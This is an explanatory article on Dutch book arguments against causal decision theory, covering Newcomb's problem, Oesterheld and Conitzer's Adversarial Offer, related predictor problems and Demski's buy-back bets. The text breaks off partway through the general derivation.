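# Dutch book arguments about causal decision theory, and the problem of a bookie who is part of the world

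## Dutch books, and two ways to value an act

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent who takes it, that together cost the agent money whatever happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who remarked in passing in 1926 that a cunning bettor could make such a book against anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability. For most of the time since then, philosophers have used Dutch books to argue about belief, but since 2019 several authors have used them to argue against causal decision theory (CDT), the view that a rational agent picks the act whose effects it expects to be best. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), ranks acts by how good the news would be that one had done them. These authors argue that a follower of CDT will accept a Dutch book in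 cases where the two theories value an act differently. Every argument of this kind needs a bookie to offer the bets, and much of the controversy is about whether a bookie can do so without becoming part of the situation that the bets are about.

### Credence, utility and the price of a bet

Decision theorists describe an agent by two kinds of number, credences and utilities. A credence is the agent's degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 for certainty that it is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. A utility measures how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

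The weights have to depend on the act, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He forgets that studying makes passing more likely. Suppose passing is worth 10 to him, the effort of studying lowers his utility by 1, and his chance of passing is 0.8 if he studies and 0.3 if he does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, and not studying has 0.3 × 10 = 3.

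Bets can be used to measure credences. Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, asks how much one would pay for a bet that pays £1 if it rains at noon tomorrow and nothing otherwise. For someone with credence x in rain, the expected payoff is x × £1 + (1 − x) × £0 = £x, so a person with credence 0.3 breaks even on average by paying 30p. This is the bet's fair price for that person, because buying and selling at 30p both have an expected gain of zero. Dutch book arguments usually assume that an agent will trade in either direction at its fair price.

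They also simplify by treating money as if it were utility. Somebody with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but refuse to take both, because losing both would mean walking home. Using small stakes, or paying prizes directly in units of utility, avoids most such complications. In the examples that follow, each dollar is worth one unit of utility to the agent, no matter how many dollars it already has.

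### A Dutch book in numbers

Red and Blue are two of several horses in a race, so at most one of them can win, and perhaps neither will. An agent's fair price is $0.30 for a bet that pays $1 if Red wins, $0.30 for a bet that pays $1 if Blue wins, and $0.80 for a bet that pays $1 if either wins. These prices are inconsistent, because the probability that one of two mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities, which here is 0.6.

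The bookie sells the agent the bet on "Red or Blue" for $0.80 and buys the two single bets from the agent for $0.30 each. The agent has now paid $0.80 and received $0.60.

| Winner | Balance of the prices | Agent collects on "Red or Blue" | Agent pays out on the single bets | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | −$0.20 | +$1 | −$1 | −$0.20 |
| Blue | −$0.20 | +$1 | −$1 | −$0.20 |
| Another horse | −$0.20 | $0 | $0 | −$0.20 |

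The bet on "Red or Blue" pays exactly when one of the single bets pays, so the prizes cancel in every row and only the difference in price remains. If the agent had priced "Red or Blue" too low, say at $0.50, the bookie would have reversed each trade and kept $0.10.

This is one instance of the Dutch book theorem. The axioms of probability require that no credence is negative, that a logical truth gets credence 1, and that if A and B are exclusive, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in each. If an agent's betting prices break any of these rules, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a net loss to one side. For example, an agent who prices a $1 bet on a logical truth at $0.90 will sell it for $0.90 and must then pay out $1.

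Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955. Roughly, an agent whose prices obey the axioms is safe from any finite set of bets of this sort. Without the converse, the theorem would give nobody a reason to obey the axioms, since obeying them might not protect an agent. Even with it, philosophers dispute what being open to a sure loss proves about an agent.

### What the bookie may know and do

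A sure loss counts against an agent's credences only if the bookie could guarantee it by exploiting those credences alone. Writers on Dutch books therefore usually assume that the bookie knows no more than the agent, cannot affect the outcome of the bets, and can settle all of them.

The condition on knowledge is needed because anyone who has already heard the result of the race can take money from an agent whose credences are faultless, and the loss then shows only the agent's ignorance. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (Armendt 1993) therefore describes a bettor who knows the agent's announced odds but has no information about the world that the agent lacks. The bookie in the horse race meets this standard, since the bookie needed only three prices and some arithmetic, both of which the agent also had.

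Losing to a bookie who can influence the outcome would be just as uninformative. If he could lame Red after selling bets on Red, he would profit from careful and careless bettors alike. Offering and accepting a bet on Red must not change Red's chances either, because the argument uses the credences the agent had before anyone mentioned a bet. Presentations of the argument tend to leave this condition unstated, and for a horse race there is little reason to state it. But a bet about what the agent will do next can violate it. If she stands to win $100 by skipping breakfast, she has a new reason to skip it, and her earlier credence that she would eat it is out of date.

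The "sure loss" in the theorem means a loss if the parties place and settle the bets, which isn't always possible. One Dutch book argument, for the principle that probabilities add up over infinitely many exclusive possibilities as well as over finitely many, requires an infinite series of bets. Nobody could finish making or paying them, so the loss is purely theoretical. Settlement also requires an outcome that the parties can establish. The winner of a race is recorded, but there may be no record to settle a bet on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

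In a diachronic Dutch book, the bookie offers the bets at different times, so he can sell the agent something on Monday and buy it back for less on Tuesday if the agent's valuation has dropped. This counts as a Dutch book only if the bookie can form the whole plan at the outset and the plan makes a profit however things turn out.

### The evidential and the causal expectation

The student's calculation used "the probability of passing if he studies" without specifying what sort of probability that is. An obvious candidate is the conditional probability P(S | A), which is the probability that S and A are both true divided by the probability of A. This works well for the student, but less well when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. Suppose a coin of unknown bias lands heads. Heads on the next toss is now more probable, although the first toss has no influence on the second.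 An act can likewise be evidence about the state of the world without influencing it, and a decision theorist then has to choose whether to count that evidence or only the act's effects.

EDT counts the evidence. Its measure of an act a is the conditional expectation

edt(a) = E(U | Act = a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s and a),

where U is utility, E stands for expectation, and the sum runs over the possible states of the world s. In words, edt(a) is how well the agent expects to do, given the news that it does a. The ratio behind P(s | a) has a meaning only if the agent gives the act some credence above zero.

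CDT counts only effects. Its measure is the counterfactual expectation

cdt(a) = E(U | do(Act = a)),

where "do" marks an intervention. One imagines somebody reaching into the situation and setting the act to a, while everything that the act does not influence stays as it was. If the states K are all beyond the agent's influence, this comes to

cdt(a) = Σ P(K) × U(K and a),

which has the same form as the formula that the philosopher David Lewis, one of the founders of the theory, gave in 1981. The weights P(K) are the same for every act. An act can be excellent evidence for K and still get no credit for it.

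Weatherson (2024) points out in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* that CDT is now a family of theories. These theories agree that if a prediction is causally independent of the agent's choice, and one act pays more than the other whichever prediction was made, that act is right. They disagree about problems in which each act is better under a different prediction. Here, "CDT" without qualification means the rule that one should choose the act with the highest cdt(a).

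### Newcomb's problem with $1 and $10

The standard case in which the two expectations differ is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. In the original, one box holds $1,000 and another may hold $1,000,000. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski 2021) uses smaller sums to make the arithmetic easier. A small box holds $1. A big box holds $10 if a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the big box, and is empty if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take both. The predictor has already filled the big box or left it empty. The agent knows all this and can take either only the big box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

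| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $10 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $11 | $1 |

Suppose the agent's credence that it will one-box is 1/2. The predictor makes no mistakes, so the agent's credence that the big box is full must also be 1/2.

Given the news that the agent one-boxes, the big box is certainly full, and given the news that it two-boxes, the big box is certainly empty. So

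edt(one-box) = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10,
edt(two-box) = 0 × 11 + 1 × 1 = 1.

EDT favours one-boxing by a wide margin. For the causal calculation the content of the box is a fixed fact that the choice cannot alter, and the agent's credence of 1/2 applies to both acts:

cdt(one-box) = 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 0 = 5,
cdt(two-box) = 1/2 × 11 + 1/2 × 1 = 6.

If p is the agent's credence in one-boxing, then cdt(one-box) = 10p and cdt(two-box) = 1 + 10p. Both values change with p, but CDT always favours two-boxing by exactly the $1 in the small box. The evidential values stay at 10 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing for any p strictly between 0 and 1.

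The theories recommend different acts, but their different values for the same act matter more to the betting arguments. Evidential theory values one-boxing at 10 and two-boxing at 1, while causal theory values them at 5 and 6. These gaps depend on how sure the agent is of what it will do. As the agent becomes certain of two-boxing, p falls to 0 and cdt(two-box) falls to 1, which is the evidential value. The gap for one-boxing widens to 10 against 0, but by then the agent is sure it will not one-box.

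### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers leave this game with $10 and two-boxers leave with $1. Critics of CDT have long counted this against the theory. In a 2012 version of the argument, which Weatherson reproduces, Ahmed and Price start from the premise that everyone can see that one-boxing has higher average returns than two-boxing. They infer that one-boxing foreseeably does better, and conclude that CDT commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option.

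The complaint gets its nickname from Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), in which he imagines one-boxers taunting two-boxers like himself with "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" He replies that two-boxers never had a choice about the riches, because the predictor had settled what was on offer before they chose and had reserved the large prize for people he expected to choose irrationally. In the small game, a two-boxer faces $1 and an empty big box, so she would have left with nothing if she had taken only the big box. A one-boxer faces $11 and leaves $1 behind. On this view, comparing the one-boxer's $10 with the two-boxer's $1 means comparing people who were offered different amounts, and each of them does better by taking both boxes.

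One-boxers need not accept the reply, as Lewis conceded. He asked whether a predictor could also enrich people for making the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard. The predictor can't, unless the reward comes as a surprise. Suppose he credibly announces that he will fill the big box for anyone he foresees making the EDT-irrational choice. If that choice is one-boxing, then one-boxing is now excellent evidence of a full box, so it has the higher edt. If it is two-boxing, then two-boxing has the higher edt for the same reason. Either way, the announcement contradicts itself. Lewis called the result a standoff, because two-boxers can still hold that a good predictor may reward irrationality, while one-boxers can still hold that an act which foreseeably goes with riches is for that reason rational.

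Later causal theorists have mostly argued that one-boxers' greater wealth does not show that one-boxing is rational. Bales (2018), in *Richness and rationality*, argues that pointing to this wealth does not settle the debate. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer concludes that the mark of rationality is the wealth an agent creates in the long run, not the wealth it ends up with. A follower of CDT can also accept that it would be wise to become disposed to one-box before the prediction, and still hold that one-boxing itself is a mistake.

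There is a more general reason not to give much weight to who ends up richer. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, observe that any decision theory earns less than some other theory in a problem that pays people simply for using the other one, so no theory could earn the most in every problem. They propose a stricter test of whether an agent will voluntarily lose money when it could walk away without losing any. Lewis's reply is much weaker in such a case, because an agent who could have kept its money by declining to play can hardly complain that the predictor had put all the good outcomes out of reach.

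Newcomb's problem is not such a case. A follower of CDT who foresees that he will two-box expects the big box to be empty, so he will pay at most $1 to play the small game, and he gets his $1 back. He can also dismiss the problem as one he will never face. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that voluntary losses would be harder to dismiss, since whoever collected the money would have an incentive to put him in that position.

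## A predictor who sells boxes: the Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer use a sale they call the Adversarial Offer to show that a follower of CDT will give away money he could have kept. A seller offers two closed boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Buyer and seller both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer has no coin or other random device whose outcome she could not predict.

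If she predicted that he would buy one of the boxes, B1 or B2, she put money only in the other. If she predicted that he would buy neither, she put money in both. The table shows the buyer's gain or loss after he has paid for the box.

| | Seller predicted B1 | Seller predicted B2 | Seller predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy B2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

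### Two values for the same box

Suppose the buyer takes B1. Given that news, the seller foresaw the purchase with probability 0.75 and left B1 empty, so the box contains $3 with probability only 0.25. Hence

edt(buy B1) = 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25,

and B2 has the same value. Buying nothing is worth 0, so a follower of EDT keeps his money. The seller expects to earn $0.25 from anyone who buys.

For the causal calculation, let p1, p2 and p0 be the buyer's credences that the seller predicted B1, B2 and no purchase. B1 contains money unless she predicted B1, so his credence that it is full is p0 + p2. For B2 it is p0 + p1. Because p0 + p1 + p2 = 1, these two credences add up to

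(p0 + p2) + (p0 + p1) = 1 + p0,

which is at least 1. Two numbers with a sum of at least 1 cannot both be below 1/2. The buyer must therefore think at least one of the boxes as likely to be full as empty, and for that box

cdt(buy) ≥ 1/2 × 3 − 1 = 0.50.

CDT thus recommends a purchase whatever the buyer's credences are. If p1 = 0.5, p2 = 0.3 and p0 = 0.2, for example, B1 is worth $0.50 more to him than its price and B2 is worth $1.10 more, so he buys B2. Once he has paid and knows which box he chose, his credence that it is full drops to 0.25, and he values it at $0.75, as the seller does. He could have foreseen this regret before he paid.

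Few causal theorists want to defend the purchase, but they could start by questioning the figure of −$0.25, which depends on the probability that a box is full *given that he buys it*. Solomon (2025) argues in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, about a closely related problem, that anyone who points to the gamblers' lower average winnings is relying on such probabilities, which causal theorists have already rejected as a guide to choice. As the buyer sees it when he chooses, the contents are fixed, at least one box has an even chance or better of containing $3, and $1 is a low price for that chance.

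The defence is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem. There, taking both boxes pays a dollar more whatever the prediction, but here neither purchase beats refusal under every prediction. The case for buying depends entirely on the buyer's credences about the prediction, and he knows that once he decides to buy a box, he will think it is probably empty. A causal theorist can fairly point out that people who refuse were usually better placed, because both their boxes were full. But the typical buyer had one full box in front of him and paid for the empty one. Over 100 sales, buyers would pay $100 and get back about $75.

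### Older problems with the same structure

The Adversarial Offer has a well-known ancestor in Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced to decision theory. In Solomon's retelling, a man meets Death in the market at Damascus and learns that they have an appointment tomorrow. Death's book, which was written weeks ago and is never wrong, lists the city where they will meet. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo. If he leans towards staying, he grows confident that the appointment is in Damascus, and fleeing looks better. If he leans towards fleeing, he grows confident that it is in Aleppo, and staying looks better. CDT isn't to blame for his death, however, because he would die whichever city he chose.

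In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells describe the Frustrater, a problem that includes a safe option. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The boxes together contain $100. A reliable predictor put all of it in B if he predicted that she would take A, all of it in A if he predicted B, and $50 in each if he predicted the envelope. The causal values of the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more and CDT never recommends the envelope. Yet people who take a box nearly always find it empty. Spencer and Wells reject the principle that one should always take an act that pays more in every state, but they defend two-boxing on other grounds.

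An agent who takes an empty box from the Frustrater forgoes $40, whereas a buyer who gets an empty box in the Adversarial Offer loses his own money. Stuart Armstrong devised an almost identical game with repeated rounds. In each round, the player says "zero" or "one". If a predictor foresaw the answer, the player loses 1 unit and plays again. If not, he wins 3 units and the game ends. He may leave at any time. To a follower of CDT, one of the two answers always seems to have at least an even chance of success, so he expects to gain at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 unit from the next round. He therefore keeps playing, and against a perfect predictor he goes on losing forever.

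Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* describes a different case in which CDT leads to a sure loss. Billy offers Suzie a choice between two bets on a proposition P. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet 1 is $9 better in both cases, so CDT recommends it. But Ahmed constructs the case so that Suzie is certain to lose Bet 1 and would have been certain to win Bet 2. The construction relies on the fact that CDT evaluates an act by its effects and ignores its causes. A causal theorist who accepts the loss has a stronger argument here than in the Adversarial Offer, since Bet 1 is better either way.

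### How accurate the seller must be

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the seller can manage with far less than 75 per cent accuracy in predicting the buyer's choice. She knows that a follower of CDT will buy one of the boxes, so she can always predict one of them and put a prize of X dollars in the other. She would be right half the time if she guessed at random. Suppose she does slightly better and is right with probability 1/2 + e.

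The buyer's credences that B1 is full and that B2 is full now add up to exactly 1, so one of the boxes is worth at least X/2 − 1 to him. This is positive if X is more than $2. The seller collects $1 and pays out X only when her prediction fails, which happens with probability 1/2 − e. Her expected profit is

1 − (1/2 − e) × X,

and this is positive if X is less than 2/(1 − 2e). Any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2e) attracts the buyer and still earns her money.

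With e = 0.05, the predictor is right 55 per cent of the time, and the upper limit on the prize is 2/0.9, or about $2.22. If she offers $2.10, the buyer values the better box at at least $0.05 more than its price, while her expected profit is 1 − 0.45 × 2.10 = $0.055 per sale. At 51 per cent accuracy, the upper limit falls to about $2.04 and her profit per sale becomes tiny, but for every e above zero, some prize makes the buyer willing to buy and still gives her an expected profit.

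Few people are that unpredictable, even when they have a reason to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the sale to rock-paper-scissors, in which most players fall into patterns that an opponent can exploit. By October 2020, one online program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 per cent more often than it lost, which means it won about 62 per cent of the rounds that weren't ties.

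### Paying to avoid the offer

The loss so far is a loss on average, and the two theories disagree about which average matters. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier choice that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer if he pays her $0.20. She doesn't try to predict whether he will pay. He knows all the rules, and he cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

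A buyer who follows CDT pays. He knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday if he gets the chance, although he may not know which one. Tuesday's purchase is not yet something he is choosing, so he treats it as he would any other uncertain event, and he expects a reliable seller to have foreseen it. Whichever box he ends up with will contain $3 with probability 0.25. The comparison on Monday is

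pay: −0.20,
do not pay: 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25.

Once he pays, he loses $0.20 whatever the boxes contain. He could have lost nothing by declining both offers. He would have paid any fee below $0.25, and the seller does not need to predict perfectly to collect it. She would slightly prefer him to refuse on Monday, because she expects to make $0.25 from him on Tuesday.

In many betting schemes, a buyer who foresees the later offers can avoid losing money. The seller might, for instance, have sold the buyer a box and then, counting on his regret, offered to undo the sale for a small fee. A buyer who foresaw this would not buy the box, because he would expect to pay to undo the purchase. Foresight does not protect him from the Monday offer, which comes before the sale and relies on his foreseeing that he will buy a box. If he wrongly expected to refuse the boxes, he would keep his $0.20, but he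 would then buy a box and lose $0.25 on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a person who followed EDT on Monday but knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the fault does not seem to lie in how the buyer reasons on Monday. CDT's defenders can question whether it is irrational for one's Monday and Tuesday selves to disagree. They can also revise CDT to evaluate whole plans, which avoids the $0.20 fee but makes no difference when the boxes come without a Monday offer. The seller could satisfy the rule that a bookie must not know more than the agent by having an outside predictor fill the boxes and hand them over closed.

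Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* builds a similar two-step problem from the Frustrater. An agent must enter one of two rooms. Room 1 contains $35, and in Room 2 she faces the Frustrater. If she knows that she always follows CDT, she knows that she would take a box in Room 2 and almost certainly find it empty, so she takes the $35, although she could have had a safe $40 in Room 2. Spencer calculates that with a less reliable Frustrater, Room 2 might be worth $26 to her, which is still less than $35.

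Spencer thinks that a perfectly rational agent can sometimes make a series of choices that guarantees a loss, so he does not rest his case on the lost $5. He argues instead that an agent who follows CDT violates what he calls the Guaranteed Principle. It requires a rational agent to prefer a choice in which some option is certain to yield a given sum to a situation in which every option yields a known smaller sum. The extra options cannot hurt someone who is sure of choosing well among them. People who expect to choose badly have good reason to violate the principle, much as a drinker may avoid the pub. Spencer therefore finds nothing wrong with entering Room 1 if one is going to follow CDT in Room 2, but he thinks it is a mistake to be an agent who needs that protection.

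In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow rejects the inference from avoidable loss to irrationality. He describes another boxes problem, in which followers of CDT pay $60 to swap a box for one they could have had for free. He grants that they cannot blame their losses on poor opportunities, but compares them to a society in which individually rational choices lead to a collective disaster.

### Could the buyer be unpredictable?

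Causal theorists would have a complete answer if nobody could predict a buyer who followed CDT. This is a demanding condition, because the accuracy calculation shows that even a slight edge would let the seller profit. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that the buyer is a deterministic computer program and that the seller has its source code, so she can run the program and see which box it buys. Anyone who insists that followers of CDT are unpredictable must conclude that no such program can follow CDT, which would be a strange limit on a theory of rational choice. The same would apply in principle to any physical agent that chooses deterministically, because someone could predict it by making an exact copy.

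A buyer can do better by tossing a fair coin to choose a box. If the seller cannot predict the toss, he picks a full box at least half the time and expects to gain at least $0.50. But CDT gives him no reason to toss the coin, because the causal value of tossing is the average of the causal values of B1 and B2, which is never higher than the larger of the two. At best, when the boxes seem equally good, he is indifferent. CDT then equally allows him to settle the tie alphabetically, which the seller can exploit. She could also break the tie herself by always leaving an extra cent in B1.

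Ahmed has used this indifference as a separate objection. In his variation on Death in Damascus, which Solomon calls Dicing with Death, the traveller may let a coin choose the city, and Death can foresee neither the toss nor its result. Ahmed thinks the traveller should obviously use the coin, and even pay for it, since it gives him an even chance of survival. Under standard CDT, he should instead go to whichever city he currently thinks Death is less likely to visit. Solomon is unsure that this is a mistake. If the traveller simply goes to Aleppo, his chance of dying is already either 1 or 0, and he doesn't know which. Using the coin makes it 1/2, which is better if the chance was 1 and worse if it was 0.

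Some followers of CDT toss coins when they are indifferent. The seller could leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will randomise, but this is unreliable because a buyer who suspects that she made that prediction will think both boxes are empty and buy neither. A better method is to watch him and remove the money from both boxes if he takes out a coin. Tossing the coin then causes the boxes to be empty, so its causal value is about −$1, and no follower of CDT will do it. He is left with the original choice and buys a box without randomising.

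One might object that this seller punishes a method of choosing, which seems no fairer than a predictor who pays people for rejecting CDT. But the buyer knows her rule and can still keep his dollar by walking away. Oesterheld and Conitzer also see no reason to think that noticing a coin toss is less realistic than predicting a choice. If the seller could not watch the buyer, she could go back to predicting whether he will randomise, and raise the prize enough to tempt him even if he suspects that both boxes are empty. If his credence that both are empty is 0.8, at least one box has a probability of 0.1 or more of being full, so a prize above $10 will tempt him. She would then have to be right more than 90 per cent of the time to profit, and the more suspicious he is, the more accurate she has to be.

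Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that CDT, properly formulated, recommends buying a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer use the buyer's credences before he deliberates. In the version Schwarz prefers, CDT recommends an act only if it has the highest expected utility at the moment of choice, when the buyer knows which way he is leaning. Leaning towards one box makes the other look better, and leaning towards refusal makes both look full. No act passes this test, which philosophers call ratifiability, and Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the predictor cannot foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer expects a profit, so he has no reason to pay $0.20 on Monday. He also does better than a follower of EDT, who earns nothing.

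A seller who has the buyer's source code can also predict how his indecision will end, and Schwarz agrees that the problem then has no stable solution. He finds refusing intuitively better than buying, and says he can't see any appeal in the idea that buying is right. Alternatively, he suggests, the norms of rationality may not cover this case, so that no option is either permitted or forbidden. Paying on Monday would then be reasonable for a buyer who for some reason expected to buy a box on Tuesday. Schwarz's reply counts against the claim that every form of CDT endorses the purchase, but it gives a predictable buyer no advice from the theory, only an intuition that he should refuse.

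A causal theorist could accept all this and reply that CDT was never meant for predictable agents. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this reply to complaining that someone has tested a car under water. They admit that there is little to say against it, but they expect few decision theorists to favor it, because the Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best. Even if CDT did not apply to predictable agents, we would still need a theory for them, since they include computer programs.

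### Refusing without becoming an evidentialist

The derivation showing that the buyer must value one box at $0.50 assumed that he has a single credence for each prediction, which may be false. He has good evidence about how often the seller is right, but perhaps very little about which prediction she made this time. Some philosophers would represent his beliefs by a set of probability distributions, including one on which B1 is probably empty and another on which B2 is probably empty.

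Oesterheld and Conitzer show how this could help. If the buyer judges each act by the distribution in the set that makes it look worst, buying B1 may be worth close to −$1, and so may buying B2, while refusing is worth $0 on every distribution. He therefore refuses on Tuesday and, foreseeing this, has no reason to pay on Monday. In Newcomb's problem with $1 and $10, he still takes both boxes, because he then gets at least $1, whereas he might get nothing if he took only the big box. More generally, a buyer who follows this rule never chooses an act that does worse than some alternative in every state.

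The rule does require the buyer to give up a principle that many find attractive. When exactly one box is full, bets on B1 and B2 are complementary, meaning that one wins exactly when the other loses. Turning down both seems odd when each costs $1 and the winner pays $3. An agent with a single probability distribution always accepts at least one, and the seller depends on this. Defenders of imprecise credences reply that an agent with too little evidence for either bet may reasonably decline both. But the rule can make the buyer equally cautious when nobody is predicting him. If a stranger had put $3 in one of the boxes on a whim, and the buyer's set of distributions were just as wide, he would refuse that offer too.

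Solomon proposes a different defence for the Frustrater case, based on risk aversion. He uses Lara Buchak's rule, which starts from an act's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. With r(p) = p², an even chance of an improvement counts for a quarter of it. Suppose the agent's credence is 0.5 that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and 0.25 for each box. Each box is then worth $31.25 to her, so she takes the envelope, which holds $40. Solomon argues that a causal theorist can recommend the envelope if such caution is rational, which he does not claim, and that otherwise the envelope's appeal comes from a familiar mistake about risk.

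The defence works less well against the Adversarial Offer. With r(p) = p², a box that has an even chance of containing $3 is worth −1 + 1/4 × 3 = −$0.25, so the buyer refuses. But if he is fairly confident that he will refuse, he will expect the seller to have filled both boxes. With the credences from Solomon's example, 0.5 for no purchase and 0.25 for each box, each box is full with probability 0.75 and is worth −1 + 0.5625 × 3, or about $0.69, so he buys one. The seller can also guarantee a sale by raising the prize above $4, because whatever the buyer's credences are, at least one box has an even chance or better of being full. To expect a profit from a prize just above $4, she needs to be right just over 75 per cent of the time, whereas she could guarantee a profitable sale to a risk-neutral buyer with just over 50 per cent accuracy.

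## The buy-back argument: a bet sold before a choice and bought back during it

Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has tried to show that followers of CDT are exploitable in general, not only in the Adversarial Offer. A causal theorist could dismiss that case as one peculiar problem, because a seller designed it to take their money. Demski considers any decision in which an agent's counterfactual expectation for some act, cdt(a), differs from its conditional expectation, edt(a). He argues that a bookie can add side bets to the decision that cost the agent money whatever it does. If he is right, a bookie can get a follower of CDT to lose money voluntarily even in Newcomb's problem, where they normally lose none.

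### Side bets on Death in Damascus

Demski published two versions of the argument. The earlier, *Dutch-Booking CDT* (Demski 2019), adds bets to Death in Damascus. Suppose the traveller is equally likely to stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. CDT then gives him a 50% chance of surviving whichever he does, but his chance of surviving conditional on either act is zero, because Death's book is never wrong.

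The bookie lets the traveller combine a side bet with his choice of city, which gives him four options: stay, flee, stay and bet, or flee and bet. The bet costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if he survives. Because he takes the bet as part of the same act, under CDT he values it with the same causal probabilities. Its expected value is 1/2 × 3 − 1 = +0.5, so he bets.

After the traveller has acted, but before he has seen anything new, the bookie offers him 0.5 for a promise to pay 3 if he survives. The traveller now knows which city he has picked, so he is sure that Death will be there, and the promise seems to cost him nothing. He takes the 0.5.

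| | Side bet | Later offer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller dies | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Traveller survives | −1 + 3 | +0.5 − 3 | −0.5 |

The two payments of 3 cancel, so he loses 0.5 even if Death makes a mistake for once.

A traveller who foresees the later offer will still take the side bet, because the bookie makes the later offer to everyone, whether or not they bet. When the traveller is choosing his city, CDT values the later deal at 0.5 − 1/2 × 3 = −1. He would like to take the side bet and then refuse the deal, for a gain of 0.5, but he knows he will accept the deal when it comes, and Demski assumes he cannot prevent this. He is left with −0.5 if he bets now and −1 if he does not, so he bets.

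This feature exposes the bookie to a risk. A traveller who declined the side bet and accepted the later offer would collect 0.5 and never have to pay anything back, because the traveller would be dead. The scheme is safe only with customers who are certain to take the side bet, as followers of CDT are.

### A cosmic ray, and a change of order

Demski considered this a rough sketch. In *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?* (Demski 2019), he asked what a general theorem would look like, what it would have to assume, and whether it failed in any interesting cases.

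Diffractor, a commenter on *Dutch-Booking CDT*, gave an example of such a failure. An agent can take a left path, worth 0, or a right path, worth −10. Very occasionally, a cosmic ray strikes the agent, which reduces its payoff by 1,000 and sends it down the right path. The agent has no other reason to go right, so going right is almost conclusive evidence of a ray. edt(right) is therefore about −1,010, while cdt(right) is about −10, because choosing the right path does not cause a ray to strike.

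The gap is enormous, but the bookie cannot exploit it with the Damascus recipe. To bet on the right path as part of its act, the agent must want to go right, so the bookie has to give it a reason. He could offer a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right and no ray has struck. Going right with this bet is worth −10 − 1 + 12 = +1, which is more than 0. But the bet gives the agent a good reason to go right, so going right is no longer a sign of a ray, and edt(right) rises to equal cdt(right), closing the gap. Diffractor concluded that Demski had found a Dutch book for Death in Damascus, but not one for every case in which the expectations differ.

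Demski replied by changing the order of the bets. Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a million. Before the choice, the bookie charges a millionth of a unit for a bet that pays 2 if the agent goes right and a ray has struck. Given its credences, the agent values the bet at about two millionths, so it buys the bet. During the choice, the bookie offers a tenth of a millionth to buy the bet back. The agent accepts because it intends to go left, in which case the bet would pay nothing. It has then lost nine tenths of a millionth of a unit. Demski accepts a loss this small, as long as it does not shrink to zero.

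He had first proposed a pair of bets in which money changed hands only if the agent went right, but dropped it because an agent that went left lost nothing. In the revised pair, the agent pays one price and receives the other whichever path it takes.

### The general bet

The 2020 version turns this reply into a proof. It starts from any decision problem with an act a for which the agent's credence P(a) is positive and cdt(a) differs from edt(a). U is the agent's utility in the original problem, without side bets.

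The bookie draws up a bet B. If the agent does a, the seller of B owes its holder

s × (cdt(a) − U),

where s is +1 if cdt(a) is greater than edt(a) and −1 if it is smaller. If this amount is negative, the holder owes it to the seller. If the agent does anything other than a, the bet is void and nobody pays. The contract states cdt(a) as a plain number, which the bookie works out before the choice. A holder of B is in effect betting that the causal estimate of a is wrong and that the truth lies on the evidential side of it.

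Just before the choice, the agent does not yet know what it will do. It expects B to pay something only if it does a, and in that case it expects U to average edt(a). So B is worth

P(a) × s × (cdt(a) − edt(a)) = P(a) × |cdt(a) − edt(a)|.

The factor s makes this value positive whichever expectation is larger. The bookie picks a positive d small enough that 2d is less than this value and sells B to the agent for 2d.

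While the agent is choosing, the bookie offers to buy B back for d. Each original act now has two versions, one in which the agent keeps B and one in which the agent sells it. Under CDT, the agent compares these options by what each would bring about. There are two cases.

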